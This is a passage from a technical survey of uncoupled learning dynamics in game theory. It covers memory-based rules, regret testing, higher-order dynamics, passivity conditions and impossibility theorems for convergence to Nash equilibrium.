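*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) extended the circle argument to players whose strategies are states of a quantum bit. Such a state corresponds to a point in a ball, so a neighbour's hidden payoffs can shift a player's equilibrium strategy in three directions instead of one. Each zero on the diagonal becomes a three-by-three block of zeros, so the trace is still zero. This result assumes that players have complete descriptions of one another's states. Players who receive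 only physical copies face another obstacle, because in some games the best reply is a transformation that no device can perform on an unknown state. In one family of four games, a learner without memory who stays put at all four equilibria can never move. Two bits of memory solve the problem, because the learner can guess which of the four states the opponent is using, test the guess each round and replace it if it fails.

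### One round of memory

Guessing and testing also help ordinary players. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) let players randomise and asked how much of the past they must remember. The players act in rounds, see everyone's actions, and follow a rule that does not change over time. The goal is for them to eventually settle on a pure equilibrium and repeat it forever, with probability one, in every game that has one.

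Remembering only the last round is not enough. Hart presented the proof with this game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is the bottom-right cell. Suppose the players have just played the top-left cell, where the row player is best-replying. Now suppose the column player's payoff changes from 0 to 1 in the top-left cell and from 1 to 0 in the bottom-right cell. In the changed game, the top-left cell is the only pure equilibrium, so a successful rule must keep the players there once they settle on it. Players who remember only one round follow the same rule every time they have just been in that cell, so if the row player had any chance of leaving, play would leave again and again. The row player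 must therefore stay. The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so the row player must also stay in the original game.

A similar change of payoffs works for every cell and for either player, so a player who is best-replying may not move. This leaves at most one player free to move in each cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | column player | row player | column player |
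| **Row 2** | row player | column player | column player |
| **Row 3** | row player | row player | nobody |

Players who start outside the bottom-right cell never reach the equilibrium there. From the other cells in row 3, the column player would have to move to reach it, but only the row player may move. In column 3 the roles are reversed. From the remaining four cells, both players would have to move at once.

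The proof relies on ties, such as the row player's three equal payoffs in column 3. In two-player games where every best reply is unique, one round of memory is enough. Each player keeps their current option if it is a best reply and otherwise picks one at random. Outside equilibrium, at least one player is not best-replying and may switch to their part of a pure equilibrium. The other player, if not already playing their part, is then not best-replying and may switch too.

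With three players, the same problem arises even without ties. Hart and Mas-Colell gave each player in Jordan's game a third option, which pays everyone 6 if all three choose it. Everyone choosing it is the only pure equilibrium. But if the players start with a mixture of the first two options, only one of them is free to move at a time, and at most one ever uses the third option.

### Two rounds of memory

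Remembering one more round removes the obstacle in every game with a pure equilibrium, for any number of players. Each player follows the same instructions:

- If everyone has repeated their action in the last two rounds, and your action was a best reply, play it again.
- Otherwise, choose among all your actions at random, with equal probabilities.

Players who repeat a pure equilibrium stay there forever. If they repeat any other combination, at least one player is not best-replying and will eventually change action. When the last two rounds differ, everyone randomises, including players who were best-replying, so there is always some chance that they will play a pure equilibrium twice in a row. No player can recognise an equilibrium alone, but after a repetition they all check their own payoffs at the same time, and if every player is best-replying, they have found one.

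In the game above, if the players' last two rounds differed and the second was not the equilibrium, they need about 104 more rounds on average to play the equilibrium twice in a row. The delay grows quickly with the number of players. If n players have two options each and the game has one pure equilibrium, they hit it with probability 1/2ⁿ and repeat it with the same probability, so they need roughly 4ⁿ rounds. That is about a million rounds for ten players and a trillion for twenty.

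Hart called this rule simple but faulted it for being an exhaustive search, taking a long time and requiring all players to use it. The rule is not adaptive, because during the search players ignore which actions have yielded high payoffs and often abandon a best reply only because the last two rounds differed.

This freedom to experiment is essential for convergence. Suppose we add only the weak requirement that players never choose the action that is currently worst. In Jordan's game, each player has two actions, so they must always choose the better one, and this best-reply behaviour does not converge to the equilibrium.

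When equilibria may be mixed, no fixed number of remembered rounds is enough to make the players' actual probabilities settle near an equilibrium. Suppose players of matching pennies remember R rounds. If they mix as the equilibrium requires, they will sometimes both show heads R times in a row. The first player, who wants to match, must then still show heads with probability close to 1/2. But in another game, the second player might do better by showing heads whatever the first does, and the first should then show heads almost always. The first player has the same payoffs and remembers the same R rounds in both games, so the player's rule must give the same probability of heads in both.

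Players can avoid this trap if they have a finite memory that can store something other than the most recent rounds. They search until they happen to repeat a whole block of rounds. Each player then checks whether their own frequencies in that block are nearly a best reply to the others'. If any player's frequencies fail this check, the search continues. Otherwise, they all stop updating their memories and randomise with those frequencies from then on. This procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium with probability one, but it is another form of exhaustive search.

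### How long any uncoupled rule must take

*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) showed that the slowness of these procedures reflects a fundamental limit, rather than a failure to find a better procedure. Each player initially knows only their own payoffs and can learn about the others' payoffs only from what the others do. Actions therefore serve as messages, so if finding an equilibrium requires a certain number of bits of communication, it also requires a corresponding number of rounds, however cleverly the players use them.

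For pure equilibria, Hart and Mansour started from a known problem in which two agents each hold a secret set of items from a common list and want to know whether their sets overlap. In the worst case, the agents must exchange as many bits as there are items on the list. Hart and Mansour used a list of all 2ⁿ combinations of actions in a game with n players and two actions each. They divided the players into two teams and gave each team one of the two sets. If the combination the players choose belongs to a team's set, each member of that team earns 2. If not, two members of the team play matching pennies against each other for a payoff of 1.

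A combination in both sets is an equilibrium, because everyone earns the maximum. At any other combination, some team is playing matching pennies, and the loser would gain by switching. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the sets overlap. The two agents can simulate the two teams, so any quick way for the players to find a pure equilibrium or establish that none exists would solve the agents' problem just as quickly. The players must therefore exchange at least 2ⁿ bits in the worst case. Each round conveys at most n bits, so they need at least 2ⁿ/n rounds. With 40 players and one round per second, this would take almost 900 years.

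When each player has four actions, the bound remains exponential even for games in which every sequence of individual improvements must end, which guarantees a pure equilibrium. It also holds on average when payoffs are chosen at random in a simple way.

For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour used another version of Jordan's game. Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on the average of 2ⁿ⁻² numbers in player 2's payoff table. Each number can take one of two values, chosen so that every combination gives a different average. Player 1 must therefore receive at least 2ⁿ⁻² bits of information. The 2003 theorem used only the fact that a player's equilibrium strategy depends on someone else's payoffs, while this argument also uses the amount of information the player needs about those payoffs.

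The size of these games is not enough to explain the delay in reaching Nash equilibrium. Although each payoff table has 2ⁿ entries, Hart and Mansour point out that players in the same class of games can reach a correlated equilibrium with an amount of communication that grows only polynomially with the number of players and the length of the payoff numbers. Hart and Mas-Colell add that rules based on regret reach approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time, during which each player uses only a tiny part of their payoff table.

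These results led Hart to claim that no general, natural dynamics *can* lead to Nash equilibrium, where the earlier claim was only that none do. The exponential bound supports this well for games with many players, at least for exact equilibria. Hart and Mansour's method could not handle approximate ones. The support is weaker for small games. The two-round rule is uncoupled, needs hardly any memory and takes about a hundred rounds in the three-by-three game. Only the requirement that players be adaptive excludes it, and Hart did not define "adaptive" exactly.

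### Regret testing

The most serious challenge to Hart's claim came from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who had published a related procedure in 2003. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes a player who sees only their own payoffs and may not know there is an opponent. The player has a collection of hats, each containing the same number of tickets. Each ticket has an action written on it, so each hat represents a mixed strategy.

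1. In every round of a long day, the player draws a ticket from the current hat, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. Occasionally the telephone rings, and the distracted player chooses an action completely at random instead.
3. In the evening, the player compares the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff from each action during telephone calls.
4. If some action did better than the hat by more than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new hat, and every hat has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

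Suppose a hunter in the Stag Hunt has a hat with ten hare tickets, and the other hunter goes for stag 90% of the time. The hat earns 2, while hunting stag during calls earns about 2.7. This gap of about 0.7 exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the hunter picks a new hat. If the other hunter keeps going for stag 90% of the time, a hat with eight stag tickets will usually fail the test too, because it earns about 0.14 less than always hunting stag. A hat with nine stag tickets earns only about 0.07 less and will usually pass.

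Foster and Young proved that this works in every finite two-player game. For any small number ε, one can choose the tolerances, the frequency of calls, the number of tickets and the length of the day so that, at every sufficiently late time, the players are within ε of an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. The result applies to what the players do at each such time, not only to their long-run averages. They don't cycle forever because they choose hats at random. Once they are near an equilibrium, only an unusual run of luck makes either of them change hats, so they stay there far longer than they took to arrive.

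The theorems about limited memory do not exclude this rule, because a player's behaviour depends on which hat they picked, and recent play does not reveal that. Those theorems also require play to stay at equilibrium, whereas under this rule an unlucky day eventually sends the players away from it and they must search again.

For this reason, Hart and Mas-Colell do not count such rules as "leading to" equilibrium, a phrase they reserve for rules under which play reaches equilibrium and stays there. This is a weak defence of Hart's claim if the purpose is to justify economists' predictions, because an economist who predicts an equilibrium would be content to be nearly right 99% of the time. Germano and Lugosi also greatly weakened this defence in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (2007). Under their modified rule, players still use only their own past payoffs,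 but their mixed strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability one in almost all finite games with any number of players.

The remaining objection is that the players search blindly. Foster and Young partly answer it by letting a player who changes hats usually adopt the action that did best that day, and only occasionally pick a hat at random. Most changes then look adaptive, but players who need a mixed equilibrium still depend on the random picks, and they may have many hats to choose from. With ten tickets per hat, a player with three actions has 66 possible hats and a player with ten actions has 92,378, so two players with ten actions have more than eight billion possible pairs of hats. Foster and Young warn against taking their rule literally as a model of how people behave, though they consider its ingredients plausible.

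## Rules with internal memory, 2005 to 2026

The 2003 theorem concerns players who respond only to their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, so they cannot take account of trends. If hunting hare earns 2 and hunting stag earns 1.9, they adjust in the same way whether the payoff to stag has been rising from 1 or falling from 3. Players who remember such changes can reach equilibria that the theorem rules out for players without memory, even without knowing anyone else's payoffs.

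A *higher-order dynamic* is a rule with internal variables in addition to the player's current strategy. Toonsi and Shamma study players who follow an ordinary rule f, such as gradient play or the replicator equation, but apply it to a modified payoff vector:

ẋ = f(x, p + φ(p, z)),  ż = g(p, z).

The list z contains the internal variables, and the correction φ depends on them. For every constant payoff vector, the internal variables must have a resting value at which the correction is zero, so any equilibrium where the ordinary rule rests is still a resting point. The rule is uncoupled because each player's equations contain only that player's own payoff vector.

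### Reacting to a forecast

One use of memory is to guess where payoffs are heading. The anticipatory rule sets

ż = λ(p − z),  φ = γλ(p − z),

where λ and γ are positive numbers. The variable z follows the payoffs with a delay, which is shorter when λ is larger. If a payoff rises steadily by 0.5 per unit of time, z settles 0.5/λ behind it, so λ(p − z) equals 0.5, the rate of change. The modified payoff is therefore a forecast of the payoff γ units of time ahead. With γ = 1, a hunter treats a stag payoff of 1.9 that is rising at this rate as if it were 2.4, and moves towards stag although hare still earns 2.

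In discrete time, a player can make a similar forecast by adding the latest change in payoffs to the latest payoffs, which requires remembering only one earlier payoff vector. With this forecast, gradient players who take steps of 0.1 in matching pennies spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. They eventually get about 2% closer with each step, because each begins to turn back before the other's change of direction has fully affected the payoffs.

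Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, added internal variables of this kind to the two oldest rules, fictitious play and gradient play. Their players see one another's actions but do not know one another's payoffs, yet they can converge to the mixed equilibrium of Jordan's game, the three-player circle that Hart and Mas-Colell used in their proof.

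Under ordinary gradient play, small deviations in Jordan's game spiral outwards at the rate 1/2. If all three players react to accurate forecasts, this rate becomes

(1/2 − γ) / (1 − γ + γ²),

which is negative once they look more than half a unit of time ahead. With γ = 1 and λ = 50, the deviations shrink about fortyfold with each turn.

With forecasting, the Jacobian still has the diagonal zeros on which the 2003 proof relied, but it gains three rows and columns, one for each player's internal variable. Each new diagonal entry is −λ because z moves back towards p at the rate λ. The eigenvalues then add up to −3λ, which no longer rules out all of them having negative real parts. The theorem therefore depended on the absence of internal variables as well as on uncoupledness.

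If only one of the three players uses this forecast, some deviations from the equilibrium still grow, whatever the values of γ and λ. But Toonsi and Shamma found that one player can stabilise the equilibrium by subtracting a running average from the payoffs and then extrapolating what remains. In a simulation with λ = 50 and γ = 5, all three players converged, although the other two used ordinary gradient play. They also converged in two simulations with small random changes to the payoffs.

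### Which mixed equilibria players can learn

In 2023, Toonsi and Shamma extended this result from Jordan's game to games in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player interactions. Their later paper, revised in May 2026, covers all finite games. Suppose that a game has a completely mixed equilibrium, in which each player uses all of their strategies, and that it is *regular*, meaning that every small joint deviation from it changes at least one player's payoff differences to first order. A regular equilibrium is isolated, with no other equilibria nearby. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that almost all finite games have only regular equilibria.

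Toonsi and Shamma proved that, for every such equilibrium, some uncoupled higher-order version of the replicator equation converges to it from all nearby starting points. The same rule still works after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs. Gradient play also has higher-order versions that work, and some players can use a replicator rule while the rest use a gradient-play rule.

Their players process payoffs in two stages. Each player subtracts a running average from the payoffs, which leaves a signal y that fades away when payoffs stop changing. A second set of internal variables ξ then turns this signal into a correction:

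ξ̇ = Eξ + Fy,  correction = Gξ + Hy.

The matrices E, F, G and H are fixed but may differ between players. The anticipatory rule is a simple rule related to this scheme.

To show that suitable matrices exist, Toonsi and Shamma treated the players as separate controllers of a single system. Each controller observes only its own player's payoffs and adjusts only the correction to those payoffs. Control engineers already knew the exact condition under which separate controllers can stabilise a linear system without exchanging information, and the players' strategies satisfy it near a regular equilibrium.

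The theorem shows only that a suitable rule exists. It does not provide a way for players to find the matrices, and it guarantees convergence only if they start close enough to the equilibrium. Someone who knew the whole game could choose the matrices and give them to the players. Each player would then need only their own payoffs, but the matrices would depend on everyone's payoffs.

### Different games need different rules

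A rule tuned to one game can fail in a game that looks almost the same. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs in Jordan's game by a positive constant μ changes neither the best replies nor the equilibrium, but forecasting gradient players with γ = 1 and λ = 50 converge only if μ is between about 0.125 and 7.1. Below that range, play moves so slowly that looking one unit of time ahead is not enough, and above it, payoffs change too fast for the internal variables to track.

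Toonsi and Shamma proved that for every linear higher-order version of gradient play that converges in Jordan's game, some value of μ makes the equilibrium unstable. When μ is very small, one player hardly responds, and the system has at least three eigenvalues close to zero. As μ grows from zero, these eigenvalues move away from zero in evenly spaced directions, so at least one gains a positive real part.

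Their later paper gives a stronger result that also covers nonlinear corrections. It compares two four-player games in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 4. A player earns 1 for the right reply to one particular other player and 0 otherwise. The games differ only in whom players 1 and 3 respond to.

| | Right reply | Responds to, in the cyclic game | Responds to, in the pairwise game |
|---|---|---|---|
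| **Player 1** | the same number | player 2 | player 4 |
| **Player 2** | the same number | player 3 | player 3 |
| **Player 3** | the number two places away | player 4 | player 2 |
| **Player 4** | the number one lower, with 4 below 1 | player 1 | player 1 |

Everyone choosing all four numbers with equal probability is an equilibrium in both games. The games pull a rule in opposite directions. For example, suppose players begin to favour odd numbers. In the pairwise game, players 2 and 3 reinforce each other's preference, because the same number and the number two places away are both odd. In the cyclic game, player 4 turns a preference for odd numbers into one for even numbers, so the preference is reversed after passing through all four players.

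Toonsi and Shamma proved that no set of four higher-order rules can make the equal mixture exponentially stable in both games. They assume that the rules are smooth near the equilibrium and that each player keeps the same rule in both games. The proof compares the determinants of the two Jacobians, which are the products of their eigenvalues:

1. Each player has three free probabilities, since the fourth follows from the others. Every Jacobian therefore has three columns for each player's strategy, plus columns for the internal variables.
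2. Player 1 responds to player 2 in one game and to player 4 in the other, and player 3 does the reverse. Swapping the three columns for player 2's strategy with the three for player 4's therefore turns one Jacobian into the other. This works only because a player's own strategy has no direct effect on its own rate of change at the equilibrium, as in the 2003 proof.
3. Every swap of two columns reverses the sign of the determinant. Three swaps leave the two determinants with opposite signs.
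4. If all eigenvalues have negative real parts, the sign of the determinant depends only on the size of the matrix, because complex eigenvalues come in pairs with a positive product. The two matrices have the same size, so at least one of them has an eigenvalue without a negative real part.

Under the ordinary replicator equation, the determinants are 1/4¹² in the cyclic game and −1/4¹² in the pairwise game, and the equal mixture is unstable in both. Forecasts with γ = 4 and λ = 50 stabilise the mixture in the cyclic game. In the pairwise game, they increase the growth rate of the preference for odd numbers from 0.25 to about 3.7.

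The impossibility result is weaker for rules with internal variables. For each regular mixed equilibrium, some uncoupled rule works, but no smooth rule of this kind works in every game. The theorem does not cover randomised procedures such as regret testing, because their players jump between strategies.

### A best reply to settled payoffs

If a designer may add any internal variables that produce convergence, uncoupledness alone is weak evidence that a rule is a reasonable model of learning. Toonsi and Shamma mention simplicity and adaptivity, and Weibull's payoff monotonicity and positivity, as existing criteria for judging whether a rule is reasonable. Weibull's criteria do not suit players who forecast. The hunter who moves towards stag because its payoff is rising has a good reason to do so, but violates payoff monotonicity.

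They therefore proposed a test for when payoffs have stopped changing and forecasts no longer matter. A rule has the *asymptotic best response* property if, whenever the payoff vector p(t) converges to a constant vector q, the player's expected payoff converges to the largest entry of q. If several strategies tie for best in the limit, the player may keep switching among them.

The replicator equation has this property if every strategy starts with a positive probability. Once payoffs settle, the ratio of a best strategy's probability to an inferior one's grows exponentially at a rate equal to their payoff difference. If hare always earns 2 and stag always earns 2.4, a hunter who starts with a 1% chance of hunting stag reaches 99% after about 23 units of time. The property fails if the hunter starts with zero probability of hunting stag.

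Gradient play and fictitious play also have the property. A player who applies the softmax directly to current payoffs lacks it, and with the same payoffs would hunt hare about 40% of the time forever.

Adding memory preserves the property if the internal variables are stable, meaning that they settle whenever payoffs do. Suppose that

ż = Ez + Fp,  φ = Gz + Hp,

and that all eigenvalues of E have negative real parts. If p converges to q, then z converges to −E⁻¹Fq, the only value at which it can rest. The correction must be zero there. The modified payoff vector therefore also converges to q, and an ordinary rule with the property will find a best reply to it.

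Internal stability is sufficient but not necessary for a strategy that remains better to win eventually. In 2013, Rida Laraki and Panayotis Mertikopoulos studied players who accumulate payoffs twice before applying the softmax. Such a strategy still wins for these players, even though their internal variables can grow without limit. They also abandon weakly dominated strategies. In the entry deterrence game, for instance, the monopolist's past gains from yielding keep raising the score of yielding relative to fighting after entry has stopped. Under the replicator equation, this effect stops when entry stops.

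### The mixed equilibrium of a coordination game

The new property matters most for equilibria that players can learn only with unstable internal variables. One is the mixed equilibrium of the left-or-right game, in which each player gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match. Toonsi and Shamma made this equilibrium stable under a higher-order replicator equation as follows. Let D be a player's payoff from left minus their payoff from right.

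| | Internal variable | Difference the player reacts to |
|---|---|---|
| **First player** | Ż = Z − D | D − 20(D − Z) |
| **Second player** | Ż = 50(D − Z) | D + 50(D − Z) |

The second player uses an ordinary forecast, one unit of time ahead. The first player's internal variable moves away from the current payoff difference. If D suddenly rises by 0.1, the difference that the first player reacts to falls by 1.9. The first player therefore avoids the second while the second follows the first, so the game temporarily resembles matching pennies. The second player's forecast then helps damp the cycle.

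The first player's rule can lead the player to the worse option even when payoffs are constant. Suppose that left always earns 1, right always earns 0, and Z starts at zero. Then D − Z equals eᵗ, and the player reacts to a difference of 1 − 20eᵗ, which starts at −19 and falls without limit. A player who starts by choosing left 75% of the time chooses it only about 4% of the time after 0.2 time units, and ends up always choosing right.

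No choice of stable internal variables can replace this rule. Toonsi and Shamma deduce this from the parity interlacing principle, a theorem in control theory, but the signs of determinants also explain it. The determinant of the whole system is the product of two others, one for the internal variables alone and one for the strategies once the internal variables have adjusted. By then the corrections have disappeared, so the second determinant is that of the ordinary replicator equation, which is −1/4. If the internal variables are stable, their determinant has the sign that stability requires, so with two strategy variables, one for each player, the whole system can be stable only if the second determinant is positive. Since it is negative, at least one player needs an unstable internal variable.

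This result gives a reason to doubt that people would learn the mixed equilibrium, in which each player earns half what they would by coordinating. Stable internal variables are enough to learn mixed equilibria that economists have better reasons to expect. Toonsi and Shamma proved that such variables are enough for gradient play to learn any isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

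Requiring stable internal variables still leaves some implausible equilibria. In one coordination game with three options for each player, ordinary forecasts stabilise a completely mixed equilibrium where the first player's payoff is 4/3, although it is 2 in each pure equilibrium. Players reach the mixed equilibrium only from a relatively small set of starting points.

### Passivity and regret

The asymptotic best response property says nothing about payoffs that keep changing. Another proposed test, *passivity*, does. Engineers call a device passive if it cannot release more energy than it initially stored and later received. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, apply this idea to a player's payoffs and strategies. Their condition compares the strategy x with any fixed strategy y, and requires a quantity V, which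 is never negative, such that

V(T) − V(0) ≤ ∫ p · (x − y) dt

for every path of payoffs, with the integral running from time 0 to time T. V plays the part of stored energy. The integral is what the player earned minus what y would have earned. Turning the inequality round shows that the player's total regret for not using y is at most V(0), however long play lasts and however payoffs change. This is stronger than having no regret in the long run, which requires only that average regret disappear.

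For the replicator equation and a pure strategy i, V can be −ln xᵢ, which changes at exactly the rate p̄ − pᵢ, where p̄ is the player's average payoff. If a player starts with two equally likely options, their total payoff therefore never falls more than ln 2, or about 0.69, below that of either option. For gradient play, V is half the squared distance between x and y, which gives a limit of 0.25 from the same starting point.

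Several rules fail this test. In one example, the first option earns sin t, which averages zero, and the second always earns 0.5. A player could average 0.5 by always choosing the second.

| Rule | Long-run average payoff | Total regret always bounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Replicator equation** | 0.50 | yes |
| **Brown–von Neumann–Nash** | 0.37 | no |
| **Smith** | 0.45 | no |
| **Softmax of current payoffs** | 0.36 | no |
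| **Gradient play towards a target** | 0.47 | no |

The last row refers to the version of gradient play that Toonsi and Shamma use to handle the edge of the set of mixed strategies. Away from the edge, and for small payoff differences, it agrees with the version that passes. Players using the rules that fail keep returning to the first option whenever it looks attractive, and leave it late. A replicator player adds up past payoffs and eventually gives up the first option.

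Memory can be compatible with bounded regret. Abdelraouf and colleagues examine players who keep a running average of their own strategy and reduce the payoff of any option they are using more than usual. Their regret stays bounded, and they can converge in zero-sum games where ordinary replicator players cycle forever. But if replicator players react to the delayed payoffs z instead of the current payoffs p, their regret can grow without limit. In an example where either option alone would average zero, such a player averages about −0.11. People often learn about payoffs late, so a rule with bounded regret under current payoffs may not protect them in practice.

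Another version of passivity reverses the results for the same rules. *Delta-passivity*, which Park and colleagues studied in 2018, replaces the payoffs and strategies in the energy condition with their rates of change. The replicator equation fails this version, while the other four rules in the table pass. A stricter form of delta-passivity guarantees stability in more games, but Park and colleagues found that with three or more strategies, no rule can satisfy it and also always move towards a best reply and stop there.

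Martins, Certório and Hankins (2024), in *Counterclockwise Dissipativity, Potential Games and Evolutionary Nash Equilibrium Learning*, sought a condition that would cover both groups of rules, and used an energy condition closely related to positive correlation. In potential games, it guarantees convergence to the set of equilibria for mixtures of imitation and many delta-passive rules, as long as imitation is not the only component. These conditions are useful for proving convergence in particular classes of games. They are less persuasive as tests of naturalness, because they leave unexplained why a learner should satisfy one kind of energy balance and not another.

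### Is a player with memory still simple?

The number of internal variables is a poor measure of simplicity. A forecasting player with 100 options remembers 100 additional numbers, while a regret matcher with as many options keeps 9,900 running totals. Forecasting also passes Hart and Mas-Colell's verbal test, because one can tell the player to expect recent changes in payoffs to continue for a while. It is also adaptive, because the player moves towards options that seem likely to pay more.

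Toonsi and Shamma describe a version in which each player sees only the payoff they receive, not the full payoff vector, and estimates the rest by occasionally trying every action. Under a suitable rule, such players can converge to any regular, completely mixed equilibrium, though the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of convergence.

The general rule is much harder to defend. Few people could explain the matrices E, F, G and H in words, and the existence theorem does not establish how many internal variables a game will require. Toonsi and Shamma do not present their rules as a description of how people learn or as a recommended method of computation.

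Choosing the numbers is a more serious difficulty, even for plain forecasts. In Jordan's game, the success of forecasts with γ = 1 and λ = 50 depends on the size of every player's payoffs, and uncoupled players do not know each other's payoffs. The same players may therefore need different settings in another game. Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round procedure uses the same instructions in every game with a pure equilibrium, but it searches at random, whereas forecasting players respond sensibly to payoffs. To choose γ and λ without outside help, forecasting players would need another simple, uncoupled rule for adjusting them from experience.

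## Rules that can be computed at each step, 2019 to 2026

If forecasting players knew one another's payoffs, they could work out an equilibrium and move towards it, but in a large game the calculation might take impractically long. Hart counted computation at each step as part of simplicity but set no limit on the amount. Computer scientists have since set one. A rule is *locally tractable* if, for any game and any current state, one can compute the next step in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description.

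The replicator equation easily satisfies this definition. For two players with n options each, computing both payoff vectors takes about 2n² multiplications, and the rest of the step takes less work. The definition doesn't limit how many steps play can take to settle.

In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2019) conjectured that, in games without coincidences among the payoffs, no locally tractable rule always converges to a Nash equilibrium, even if it may converge very slowly and use every player's payoffs. For one game with such coincidences, they thought that no rule of any kind would converge, citing an incomplete 2012 argument by Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin.

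### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) gave a full proof in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, using a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had published in 1986.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| **Row 3** | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

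The six cells in bold are equilibria. Changing one player's choice at a time leads from top left to top right, middle right, centre, bottom middle, bottom left and back to top left. Every mixture of two consecutive cells on this route is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

This can happen only because the game is *degenerate*. In a nondegenerate two-player game, a mixed strategy that uses k options has at most k pure best replies. Here column 2, played alone, has three, since every row earns 0 against it. Almost all games are nondegenerate, because tiny random changes in the payoffs break such ties.

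The theorem concerns continuous, deterministic rules that depend only on the current state. Milionis and colleagues require two things of them:

- Players stay put at every Nash equilibrium.
- There is a progress measure, or *Lyapunov function*. This is a continuous function of the state that falls along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value throughout any connected group of equilibria.

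No rule meets both requirements in this game. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, give a short general proof, which one can picture here with a rubber sheet:

1. The players' joint strategies form a solid four-dimensional shape without holes, so one can stretch a sheet across the loop inside it.
2. Let every point of the sheet move as the rule prescribes. The edge stays where it is, because it consists of equilibria, and the sheet does not tear, because the rule is continuous.
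3. The progress measure is lowest on the loop and falls everywhere else. After some time, the whole sheet must therefore lie inside a thin tube around the loop.
4. Such a tube has a hole in the middle, so no sheet inside it can span the loop. This is a contradiction.

The theorem allows players to converge to an equilibrium from every starting point. For example, suppose both players move straight toward the top-left cell, slowing to a stop if they meet another equilibrium. They always end at an equilibrium, but they don't always stay close to one when they start close to it. If each starts with probability 0.999 on the second option and 0.001 on the first, they leave the nearby central equilibrium and cross to the other side of the loop. Halfway there, each uses the two options equally often and could gain 0.5 by switching to the first. An economist who claims only that players eventually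 reach an equilibrium can therefore accept the theorem.

Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε. This version also covers nondegenerate games whose payoffs are close enough to those in the table. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of the original game still surround a hole when ε is 0.09. But the result requires players to stay put at every approximate equilibrium, and a player who could gain 0.05 has no obvious reason to stay put.

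Soleymani and colleagues found the same obstacle in a zero-sum game where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is a quadratic function of them. The game's local equilibria, where no small change of strategy raises a player's payoff to first order, form a six-sided loop and one separate point. Adding internal memory does not remove the obstacle if the memory has to settle at the same value at every equilibrium. The theorems do not hold for randomised rules, because players who keep jumping to random states eventually land near an equilibrium.

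### Two families of convergent rules

A nondegenerate game has a finite, odd number of isolated equilibria. The progress measure can therefore have a different value at each one, and the equilibria don't form a loop that a sheet could span. Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that converge in all nondegenerate games.

The first family consists of precomputed rules, like the one that moves hunters straight to a chosen equilibrium. Such a rule must stop at any other equilibrium on the way, so Milionis and colleagues made the speed proportional to the players' total possible gain from switching to best replies. The progress measure is the distance to the chosen equilibrium.

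Suppose the chosen equilibrium in the Stag Hunt is for both players to hunt stag. If both start with probability 0.1 of hunting stag, their probabilities stay equal, so they reach the mixed equilibrium at 2/3 and stop there. If they start at 0.1 and 0.2, they don't pass through the mixed equilibrium, and they reach the chosen one.

The second family gives each equilibrium its own part of the strategy space. The construction projects the equilibria onto a line, chosen so that no two land on the same point, and numbers them in order. It then cuts the space at each even-numbered equilibrium, perpendicular to the line. With 2k + 1 equilibria, this makes k flat walls and k + 1 solid pieces, an odd total of 2k + 1 polytopes.

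In the Stag Hunt, one can project onto the first hunter's probability of hunting stag, which is 0, 2/3 and 1 at the three equilibria. The only wall is at 2/3, where the first hunter's probability stays fixed and the second's moves towards 2/3. The hunters move towards the equilibrium where both hunt hare if the first hunter's probability is below 2/3, and towards the one where both hunt stag if it is above.

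Biggar and colleagues blend the two motions near a wall to keep the rule continuous. If both hunters' probabilities are 1/3, they are halfway between the wall and the left edge, so the rule gives the two motions equal weight. The wall's motion raises the second hunter's probability, while the motion toward the hare equilibrium lowers both probabilities. If the two motions are equally strong, their effects on the second hunter cancel and only the first hunter's probability changes.

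Like the first family, this one does not depend on incentives. If the first hunter hunts stag with probability 0.9 and the second never does, the first increases that probability, even though hunting stag earns nothing.

### What an efficient version would imply

Both constructions start from one or more known equilibria. Biggar and colleagues showed that any method for computing the steps without first finding an equilibrium would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

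The complexity class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class PPAD contains the search problems that one can translate efficiently into finding a Nash equilibrium. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) explains another standard way to define PPAD, which uses the problem of finding another endpoint in a network described by two circuits when one endpoint is given. If P = PPAD, a computer could find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal, but no one has proved that they differ.

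The proofs for the two families rely on a fast method for finding any equilibria on a given line through the strategy space. Take the states of the Stag Hunt in which both hunters hunt stag with the same probability λ. Each then earns 2 − 2λ + 3λ² on average. At an equilibrium, neither hare, which earns 2, nor stag, which earns 3λ, can earn more than this. These conditions become

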